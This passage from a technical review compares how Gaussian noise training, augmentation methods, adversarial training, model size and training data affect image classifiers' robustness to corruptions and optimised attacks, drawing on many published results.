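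Equal weights give the largest possible gap for L∞ changes. A classifier that used only 100 pixel values would have a ratio of 10. For L2 changes, the ratio between the worst direction and a typical random one is √d for any weights. Real networks are not linear, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not predict its exact size.

### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how closely neural networks follow the linear case. They used Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, the error rate μ under this noise determines the L2 distance r from the clean image to the nearest error:

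r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate μ of 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√d, or 5.54, away from the original. The classifier is right on 99% of these copies, yet the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical copy is.

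The formula also shows why reducing errors in random noise protects so little against attacks. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.233 to 0.258. To increase it to 0.5, a common L2 radius in research on attacks, the error rate in this noise would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. PGD may miss closer errors, so the true distances could be shorter.

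Part of the result holds for any classifier. If the error rate on noisy copies of a photograph is μ, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, so it does not prove that the clean photograph has an error nearby.

The formula may also explain why training on tiny changes can help with much larger ones. If the nearest error moves from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2, a linear classifier can tolerate twice as much noise before its error rate reaches 1%. On CIFAR-10, the typical length of that noise rises from 2.4 to 4.8. Kireev and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why training with an L2 radius of 0.1 helps against common corruptions about ten times as large, although corruptions are more varied than Gaussian noise.

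In Ford and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a model could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

Adversarial robustness did not carry over to random noise for handwritten digits. Under Gaussian noise, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, accuracy was 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

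Testing on noisy images can also expose false defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that only hid gradients from attackers, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. This check takes little compute and does not depend on how well an attack searches for adversarial examples.

### Overfitting to one amount of noise

Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained on noise can overfit to one particular amount of it, a problem they call *σ-overfitting*. This makes it harder to substitute noise training for adversarial training, even though noise training takes less computation and robustness to noise is closely linked to robustness to attacks.

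In an image with thousands of values, Gaussian noise nearly always has a length close to σ√d, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and d is the number of values. With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, that length is about 2.77. Training on noise of this strength lowers the average loss at that distance from the original image but does not directly control the loss at smaller distances. Kireev and colleagues measured the loss of a network trained this way on 1,000 test images with different amounts of noise. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose when they used less noise.

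The adversarial objective is the highest loss within the radius, so keeping it low also keeps the loss low at every smaller distance. The table compares the two approaches on ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 55.2% |
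| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 48.4% |

Leaving half the training images clean removes much of the problem, but on ImageNet-100 the network trained this way still had about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.2 that it had at σ = 0.45.

Covering the inside of the ball may only partly explain why adversarial training avoids σ-overfitting. Kireev and colleagues used single full-length attack steps, so their adversarial images also lay at the edge of the ball. They give the much smaller size of the changes as another likely reason. A radius of 0.1 leaves little room inside the ball for the loss to rise.

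σ-overfitting explains why noise training can look weak, but not why adversarial training should beat it in general. With noise on half the images, noise training did better than L2 training on both sets of corrupted images. That comparison favours noise training, because both test sets include Gaussian noise and two similar corruptions.

### High and low frequencies

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, and the link with Gaussian noise does not explain why. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based on frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

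Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and sharp edges. Fog and low contrast mainly alter low frequencies, while blur mainly removes high ones. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but it stands out most at high frequencies because photographs have so little content there.

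Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When the researchers added stronger noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

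They also tested the explanation directly by filtering high frequencies out of the images before they reached a network, so the network had to rely on low ones. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on five of the 15 corruptions, along with the average over all 15.

| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | Low-frequency filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
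| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The filtered network trained without noise or attacks, yet it gained and lost accuracy on the same corruptions as the networks trained with them. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies causes at least part of the pattern.

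Ordinary networks rely on high frequencies because they help classify clean photographs. In another experiment, a network correctly classified more than half of ImageNet's test images from high-frequency detail that people can barely see. Noise and small pixel attacks easily disrupt this detail, so training on images altered in these ways pushes the network towards the coarser content that fog and low contrast damage.

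Adversarial training helps on some corruptions and hurts on others, so whether it seems to help overall can depend on the score used. It raises average accuracy in the table by nearly 4 points. But Yin and colleagues also calculated a mean corruption error relative to the ordinary network, and by that measure adversarial training scored 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. The ordinary network makes few errors on fog or brightness, so extra errors on those corruptions weigh heavily in the relative score.

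The frequency account fails for training against fog. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. A network trained on this noise became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of a photograph's content. Fog also makes objects fade into the background, which added noise does not reproduce.

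Filtering out certain frequencies is not a simple defense against optimised changes either. Attacks on the ordinary network contained relatively more high-frequency energy than photographs do, but attacks on the adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies. If a defender filters out high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, an attacker can search for changes that use the remaining frequencies.

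Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, and they attribute the gains to the variety of its edits. But they removed only the brightness and contrast edits, so some of the gains may come from other edits that resemble the test corruptions. AutoAugment helped much less in the AugMix paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues removed all the edits that overlapped with the test corruptions, though they also used different networks.

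### Resemblance to the test distortions

Mintun and colleagues developed a measure of how closely a set of augmentations resembles a corruption. They apply each image change t to a sample of images and record the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network:

f(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

where h(x) is the list of values in that layer. The *minimal sample distance* is the distance between the average f(c) of a corruption and the closest f(a) among 100,000 randomly drawn augmentations. Only the closest augmentation counts because a few similar training images can be enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

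They then trained networks with all 512 possible combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks trained with closer augmentations generally made fewer errors. Brightness was an exception. The distance also failed to predict how well AutoAugment would do on fog.

If resemblance matters, augmentation should help less on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues built. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

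| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On the new corruptions, every augmentation method's advantage over ordinary training shrinks, and Patch Gaussian's falls from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five networks that are robust for other reasons, such as larger training sets or different designs, have no consistent rise in error, so the new corruptions do not seem harder in general.

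Improvements vary widely between corruptions, which is not visible in the averages. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on a pattern called "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. A benchmark with a slightly different selection of corruptions could therefore give a very different average.

Resemblance explains much of the variation between augmentation methods, but it does not explain why adversarial training helps. Adversarial training with an L2 radius of 0.1 improves accuracy on glass blur, even though its pixel changes look nothing like blur. The benefit of training on Stylized ImageNet is also hard to explain by resemblance, since the repainted images do not obviously resemble any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training changes how the network uses texture, which would fit the frequency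 account better.

### Memorised distortions

Training on a distortion sometimes teaches a network to handle only that distortion. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 broad classes, using one type of distortion per network. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes each pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on uniform noise.

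Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. On the missing noise, the networks reached 11% to 14% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for networks trained on that noise.

A similar experiment by Yin and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C had a very different outcome. They trained each network on all the corruptions but one and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy on the contrast corruption was also 90.2%, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training.

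CIFAR-10-C includes several similar kinds of noise and blur, so a network trained without one of them still trains on similar ones. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the networks of Geirhos and colleagues also trained on one kind of noise when the other was left out. Their test may have been harder, since they used larger photographs and, before adding uniform noise, turned the images grey and reduced the contrast to 30%.

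Training newer networks on one distortion can also fail to help with others. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer trained on millions of images and trained it further on 10,000 blurred or noisy ones. They call this adversarial training, but the distortions were random. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made little or no difference on noisy images, and training on noise made little or no difference on blurred ones.

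This result counts somewhat against the frequency account. If noise training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, it should also help with blur, which removes that detail. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, noise training did raise accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1%, although it lowered accuracy on motion blur. The further training in Gao and colleagues' study may have been too brief to change which frequencies the transformer used. Their test set of 1,000 images may also have been too small to detect a gain of one or two percentage points.

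Gao and colleagues also examined the transformer's layers. After the transformer was trained on a distortion, the correct class became its leading answer at an earlier layer, but the features it extracted from clean and distorted copies of an image were about as similar as before. This suggests that the transformer mostly learned to better use the features it already had, which may be why the improvement did not extend to other distortions.

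Memorisation may be less of a problem when the original training set is very large. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes later tests of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness overall, but none did on heavily blurred images.

### Flat minima

Yoo and Yoon offer a more general theory of why augmentation helps. If the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, the network is at a *flat minimum*. If it rises quickly, the minimum is sharp. The theory connects augmentation to flat minima, and flat minima to robustness, in three steps:

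1. A small change to an image affects the network's output in the same way as some small change to its parameters. A network with low loss on all images close to the training images therefore also has low loss for all parameters close to its own.
2. Suppose augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, and the network fits all of them perfectly. Then the sharpest minimum that training could reach is at least as flat as the sharpest one possible without augmentation.
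3. The error on new, distorted images is less than the sum of three terms: the error on the augmented training images, half a measure of how much the distorted images differ from the original data, and a term that shrinks as the region covered by augmentation grows.

The proofs treat the network as linear for small changes. They also assume that it can represent any function and that training reaches zero loss on the augmented images. Step 2 compares the sharpest possible minima, not the ones that training is likely to find.

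The limit in step 3 is also of little use for severe distortions. When clean and distorted images are easy to tell apart, as with heavy fog, the middle term approaches 1 and the theorem allows an error rate of up to 100%. Augmentation does not reduce the middle term.

The assumption that augmentation can produce every nearby image is especially doubtful. For a given choice of edits, an AugMix image depends on at most 12 continuous random numbers (nine edit strengths, two free chain weights and the share of the original), too few to produce every possible change to the 3,072 values of a small image. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix images were within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.1% for PixMix and 0.01% for DeepAugment. These percentages do not show whether the images cover every direction around the original.

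The table shows their error rates on corrupted images and under PGD attacks.

| Test | Ordinary | AugMix | PixMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 30.5% | 15.2% | 10.6% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 59.1% | 42.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 69.4% | 69.3% | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack | 77.7% | 70.7% | 65.2% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attack | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
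| ImageNet, L2 attack | 76.2% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet, L∞ attack | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Some of these results fit the theory. DeepAugment produced almost no nearby images on CIFAR and did not help there. On ImageNet, it produced about as many as AugMix and had the lowest error on corrupted images. But AugMix did not help on ImageNet-C even though it produced nearby images, and PixMix did better than AugMix on CIFAR while producing far fewer nearby images.

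The DeepAugment result on CIFAR-10 also conflicts with the large gains that Kireev et al. and Calian et al. found. Yoo and Yoon may have applied the method differently, so DeepAugment's failure in their experiments is weak evidence that augmentation needs nearby images.

Under L∞ attacks, every network in the table misclassified nearly all images, so any flatness gained from augmentation gave no useful protection against them. Flatness also depends on how it is measured. On CIFAR-10, DeepAugment gave the flattest minimum by one measure but a sharper minimum than ordinary training by another.

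### From pixel changes to snow and warps

None of these accounts directly explains why Lp adversarial training helps against optimised snow or warps, as it did with ResNet-50. One possible reason is that PGD calculates the slope for each snowflake from the slopes for the pixels. If adversarial training made all the pixel slopes ten times smaller, the slopes for every snowflake and every displacement in a warp would also be ten times smaller. The attacker would then gain less from each small step, even though the network had never trained on snow.

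This argument holds only for small steps, because the slopes change as the image changes. Small slopes at the clean image don't seem to be enough to make a model robust to random corruptions. Kireev and colleagues tried *gradient regularization*, which penalises large pixel slopes directly, and found that it helped less on CIFAR-10-C than L2 adversarial training. They did not test it on optimised snow or warps.

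In the 2020 benchmark, L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except Fog, an exception that the frequency account could explain. Fog mainly changes the low frequencies that adversarially trained networks rely on, while snowflakes and shifted edges probably change more of the fine detail. However, Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies of random corruptions and small pixel attacks, not of optimised fog, snow or warps.

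## Comparisons across model sizes

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, or from smaller networks. Many current image models are more than ten times larger, and a ranking from ResNet-50 may not apply to them. Adversarial training still clearly leads on optimised distortions in ConvNeXt-base, a newer network with 89 million parameters. But large networks trained without it have also improved greatly, and they now do better on some of the attacks. On random distortions, augmentation helps a larger network about as much as a small one.

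### The lead of adversarial training in two networks

Kaufmann and colleagues report UA2 with and without L∞ adversarial training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 design that borrows ideas from vision transformers. The adversarially trained networks in the table used a radius of 4/255.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 million | 89 million |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.8% |
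| Clean accuracy, L∞ training | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| UA2, ordinary training | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| UA2, L∞ training | 7.9% | 22.3% |
| Difference in UA2 | 6.3 points | 12.6 points |
| Ratio of the UA2 scores | 4.9 | 2.3 |

From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-base, the lead doubles in percentage points but halves as a ratio. The difference in points is more useful to a developer because it shows how many more images are classified correctly, about 6 in every 100 attacked images for ResNet-50 and 13 for ConvNeXt-base. The ratio for ResNet-50 is high mainly because its ordinary score is close to zero. With the 1.0% baseline that Kaufmann and colleagues give elsewhere, the ratio would be 7.9 instead of 4.9.

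Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy less in the larger network, by 7.7 points compared with 12.2 in the smaller one. By the break-even formula used earlier, it becomes worthwhile for ResNet-50 when attackers distort about 66% of all images, and for ConvNeXt-base at about 38%.

The two ConvNeXt networks may differ in more than adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues do not say who trained the L∞ version or on which images. If its developers used a larger dataset, part of the 12.6 points would come from the data.

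A small difference in design could also affect robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaced the first layer of ConvNeXt, which shrinks the image sharply, with several layers that shrink it more gradually. In the smallest ConvNeXt, trained only on L∞ attacks, this raised accuracy under those attacks from 48.6% to 49.5%, and under L2 attacks, which the network had not seen, from 38.0% to 48.4%.

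The training radius of the L∞ ConvNeXt is also uncertain, because one table in the paper lists it as 4/255 and another as 8/255. If 8/255 is right, the matching ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 10.0%, and the lead grows from 8.4 to 12.6 points instead of doubling. The smaller radius seems more likely, because the table with 8/255 probably contains copying errors. It lists DINOv2's accuracy under L∞ attack as 27.7%, which is DINOv2's UA2 in the other table.

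### Augmentation in newer training recipes

"Ordinary training" differs between the two networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 was trained with little more than random crops and flips. The standard ConvNeXt recipe uses Mixup, CutMix, random edits, random erasing of image patches, and longer training. The ConvNeXt comparison is therefore between adversarial training and fairly heavy augmentation.

Augmentation could explain much of the progress from older to newer networks of similar size. The smallest ConvNeXt has 28 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50, and a UA2 of 5.1%, while a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix scores 6.1%. L∞ training at 4/255 leads this CutMix baseline by only 1.8 points on ResNet-50, so its lead appears to grow even more steeply with model size.

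That comparison puts the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, however, if its training used little augmentation. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix to TRADES raised UA2 by 6 to 8 points, and it might have a similar effect on ImageNet. The L∞ ConvNeXt's training may also have included heavy augmentation, in which case its 22.3% is a result of both methods. A clean test would require training each size of network with neither method, with augmentation alone, with adversarial training alone, and with both. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report such a test for ImageNet.

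Neither version of the benchmark shows how AugMix or PixMix would rank in larger networks under optimised distortions. Both versions used only ResNet-50 to test AugMix on ImageNet, and the 2023 version tested PixMix only on CIFAR-10.

### Growth without adversarial training

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2 at three sizes, all without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a new normalisation layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images before it sees any labels.

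| Parameters | V1 clean accuracy | V1 UA2 | V2 clean accuracy | V2 UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 29 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

A sevenfold increase in size raises UA2 by 5.5 points for V1 networks and 9.3 points for V2 networks. The training recipe and design matter about as much as size. The smallest V2 network matches a V1 network three times its size. V2 also keeps improving between 89 and 198 million parameters, while V1 gains only 0.9 points over that range.

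Increasing model size beyond 198 million parameters brought no further gain. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, which has roughly 660 million parameters, has a UA2 of 17.7% in the main results table but 19.1% in the paper's text. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that increasing size helps, but with diminishing returns. ConvNeXt-V2-huge is about seven times as large as the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base but scores lower, so adversarial training helped more here than a large increase in size.

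Training on more labelled images barely raised UA2 either. The 198-million-parameter V2 network trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images has a UA2 of 19.1%. A version also trained on about 14 million images from a larger ImageNet collection has a UA2 of 19.2%, although its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher.

In the 2020 version of the benchmark, size made almost no difference at all. Kang and colleagues measured these mUAR scores, which are on a different scale from UA2:

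| Network | Clean accuracy, 100 classes | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 84.1% | 12.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 13.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9% | 13.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on about 1 billion images | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 95.1% | 23.2 |

SqueezeNet has about 1 million parameters and ResNeXt-101 has 88 million, yet their scores differ by 0.6. Losses on some distortions partly cancelled gains on others. From ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, the score rose from 13.5 to 20.7 on L1 pixel changes and from 9.5 to 12.4 on Snow, but fell from 20.3 to 14.1 on Fog. AugMix on ResNet-50 beat a network more than three times as large that was trained on about a thousand times as much data.

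Differences in attacks and scoring may explain part of the conflict between the two versions. Another possibility is that extra capacity helps against optimised distortions only when the training is demanding enough to use it. The older networks were probably trained with little augmentation, while every ConvNeXt was trained with a lot. Training ResNets of several sizes with a modern recipe would test this.

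### DINOv2 and the adversarially trained networks

DINOv2 ViT-large has the highest UA2 in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results, at 27.7%. It has about 300 million parameters and no adversarial training. A ViT-base with L∞ adversarial training and about 90 million parameters scores 25.8%. The table also includes two ConvNeXts, of which only ConvNeXt-V2-large was also trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

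| | DINOv2 ViT-large | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ViT-base, L∞ | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 87.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| JPEG | 14.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| Wood | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Snow | 14.2% | 4.0% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Elastic | 42.6% | 39.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| Glitch | 17.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2% | 16.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
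| Pixel | 17.2% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 29.9% | 23.1% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| UA2 | 27.7% | 19.2% | 25.8% | 22.3% |

Both adversarially trained networks do better than both of the others on JPEG, Wood and Snow, but worse on the remaining five attacks. On ResNet-50, L∞ training improved accuracy under all eight. The adversarially trained networks here are smaller, which explains some of the difference but probably not all. Swin-base, an ordinary transformer of about the same size, has a UA2 of only 15.2%, yet it is more accurate than both of them on Elastic (31.4%), Glitch (16.2%) and Gabor (32.0%).

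Excluding the JPEG attack reverses the order of ConvNeXt-V2-large and the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base, which then average 21.9% and 20.0% respectively. Of the core attacks, JPEG is arguably the closest to what L∞ training prepares a network for, because it makes many small changes across the image.

DINOv2's first place is also fragile because it depends on Kaleidoscope, where DINOv2 leads the ViT-base by 38 points. Over the other seven attacks, DINOv2 averages 25.1% and the ViT-base 28.3%. As noted earlier, PGD may also search poorly on DINOv2. If a stronger search reduced DINOv2's JPEG accuracy to zero and nothing else changed, its UA2 would be 25.9%, level with the ViT-base.

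A weak attack can also make a larger model look more robust than a smaller one when it isn't. Under ordinary PGD with an L∞ radius of 4/255, DINOv2 ViT-large has an accuracy of 15.3%, compared with 11.4% for the smaller DINOv2 ViT-base. The attacks from AutoAttack reduce both accuracies to zero.

DINOv2 differs from the L∞-trained ViT-base in data and training method as well as size, since it learned from 142 million selected images without labels. Even if DINOv2's first place were secure, it would not show the effect of size alone.

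### Random distortions and larger networks

On ImageNet-C, the benefit of augmentation hardly shrinks as networks grow. In the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured mean corruption error (mCE) for networks of three sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | DeepAugment and AugMix | Pretraining on about 1 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.7 | 53.6 | – |
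| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 69.3 | – | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88 million | 66.7 | 44.5 | 51.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lower mCE by 23.1 points on ResNet-50 and 22.2 on ResNeXt-101. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowers it by 10.0 points without augmentation and 9.1 with it. The two gains are nearly additive, and augmentation lowers mCE about twice as much as tripling the model's size. In separate runs with different code, greater depth also lowered mCE, from 80.6 for ResNet-50 to 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a ResNet-500.

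The augmented ResNeXt-101 also beat the one pretrained on a billion images, on every corruption except fog and brightness. On ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, the pretrained network did better, with 24.2% error compared with 47.9% for the augmented one. Its pretraining images came from Instagram, where such renditions are common, so it had probably already been trained on similar images.

Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 10 points for both ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, so greater depth did not reduce the harm.

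The reversal between random and optimised distortions also appears in newer designs. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three small networks on a sample of 1,000 images, using the eight core attacks. They ran each attack with random settings, with settings optimised against a ResNet-50, and with settings optimised against the network being tested.

| Network | Random | Optimised against ResNet-50 | Optimised against itself |
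|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small, ordinary | 69.2% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, ordinary | 74.7% | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Swin-small, L∞ 4/255 | 58.2% | 50.4% | 21.4% |

The adversarially trained network is best only in the last column. The ordinary networks stay ahead when attackers prepare the images on a different network. Attack images prepared on the adversarially trained Swin-small were somewhat more effective than those prepared on ResNet-50, but ViT-small still had an accuracy of 53.3% and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny 65.3%. For newer networks, the value of adversarial training may depend heavily on whether attackers have access to the model.

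### Separating model size from the amount of data

Larger networks usually train on more images, so it is hard to tell whether size or data helps. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two effects using 36 existing models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on random colour changes, overlaid geometric masks, inserted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. They call these changes attacks, but none used the model's gradients, so they count as random distortions in this report.

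Their measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training images went with an ASR about 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with one about 13.4 points lower. A fit that included both gave

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

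Most of the apparent effect of data disappears in this formula, where a tenfold increase in images lowers ASR by less than half a point at a fixed model size.

The formula probably understates the value of data. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the mCE of the same ResNeXt-101 by 15 points by using a thousand times more images. Zimmerli and colleagues themselves found that more data nearly always helped a given design of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. Comparing 36 finished models mixes the effect of data with the effects of design, image quality and training method.

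Those other differences can be large. For DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the formula predicts an ASR of about 20%, but its measured ASR was 10.3%, the best of all 36 models. Two SigLIP models did nearly as well after training on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success to its carefully selected training images, though its training method could also have contributed.

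Training a smaller model on a distortion can make up for its size, but only on similar distortions. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks. On a different mask with the same colours, the model's accuracy was about as close to human accuracy as that of DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The benefit did not carry over to masks in new colours.

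### Adversarial fine-tuning at three sizes

Developers often fine-tune a network that someone else has trained, adapting it to a small dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested adversarial fine-tuning on 40 pretrained networks in three size groups (5 to 10 million, 25 to 30 million, and 80 to 90 million parameters) and six small datasets, including pets, cars and satellite images. All the networks trained on L∞ changes with a radius of 4/255, using either the standard min-max objective or TRADES. The tests covered clean images, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks from AutoAttack, and eleven kinds of random corruption.

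Large networks did best. Averaged over all datasets and types of test, the top-ranked configuration in each size group reached an accuracy of about 53% for small networks, 55% for medium and 66% for large. The best configuration overall was a ConvNeXt-base with ordinary supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, fine-tuned with TRADES. The advantage of TRADES over the min-max objective also grew with network size.

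Networks with adversarial pretraining gained the least from being larger. The study measured the gain from medium to large networks as the difference between their scores divided by the average of the two. It was 12% for adversarial pretraining, 43% for ordinary supervised pretraining and 80% for self-supervised pretraining on images alone. The large networks therefore scored about 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3 times as much as the medium ones. The scores appear to be points awarded for rank, so these figures do not translate into gains in accuracy.

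According to the study, the gain was small because medium networks with adversarial pretraining already ranked well. The 12% figure is uncertain because only five of the 40 networks had this pretraining, and it also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. The best of these five networks ranked ninth after 50 passes through the data, but networks from this group took the top three places after five passes or when only the last layer was trained.

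Robustness to different image changes also seemed more closely correlated in larger networks. The average correlation between a configuration's ranks on different types of test was 0.61 for small networks, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.85 for large ones. Larger networks may therefore face less of a trade-off between robustness to random changes and robustness to optimised ones. The correlation could also be higher because some large configurations were much better than others on all the tests. The study included no networks fine-tuned with augmentation alone, so its results cannot show whether adversarial training keeps its advantage.

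### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

Adversarial training requires so much computation that it was long limited to fairly small networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation with a two-stage method called AdvXL and used it to train ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, on about a billion web images.

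The first stage trains the network on 5.12 billion image samples of 84 × 84 pixels, with two attack steps for each. These images have about a seventh as many pixels as 224 × 224 images, so each pass through the network needs far less computation. The second stage uses larger images and three attack steps, but only about 45 million samples.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The previous records follow from the margins that Wang and colleagues report.

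| Network | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous records | – | 59.6% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
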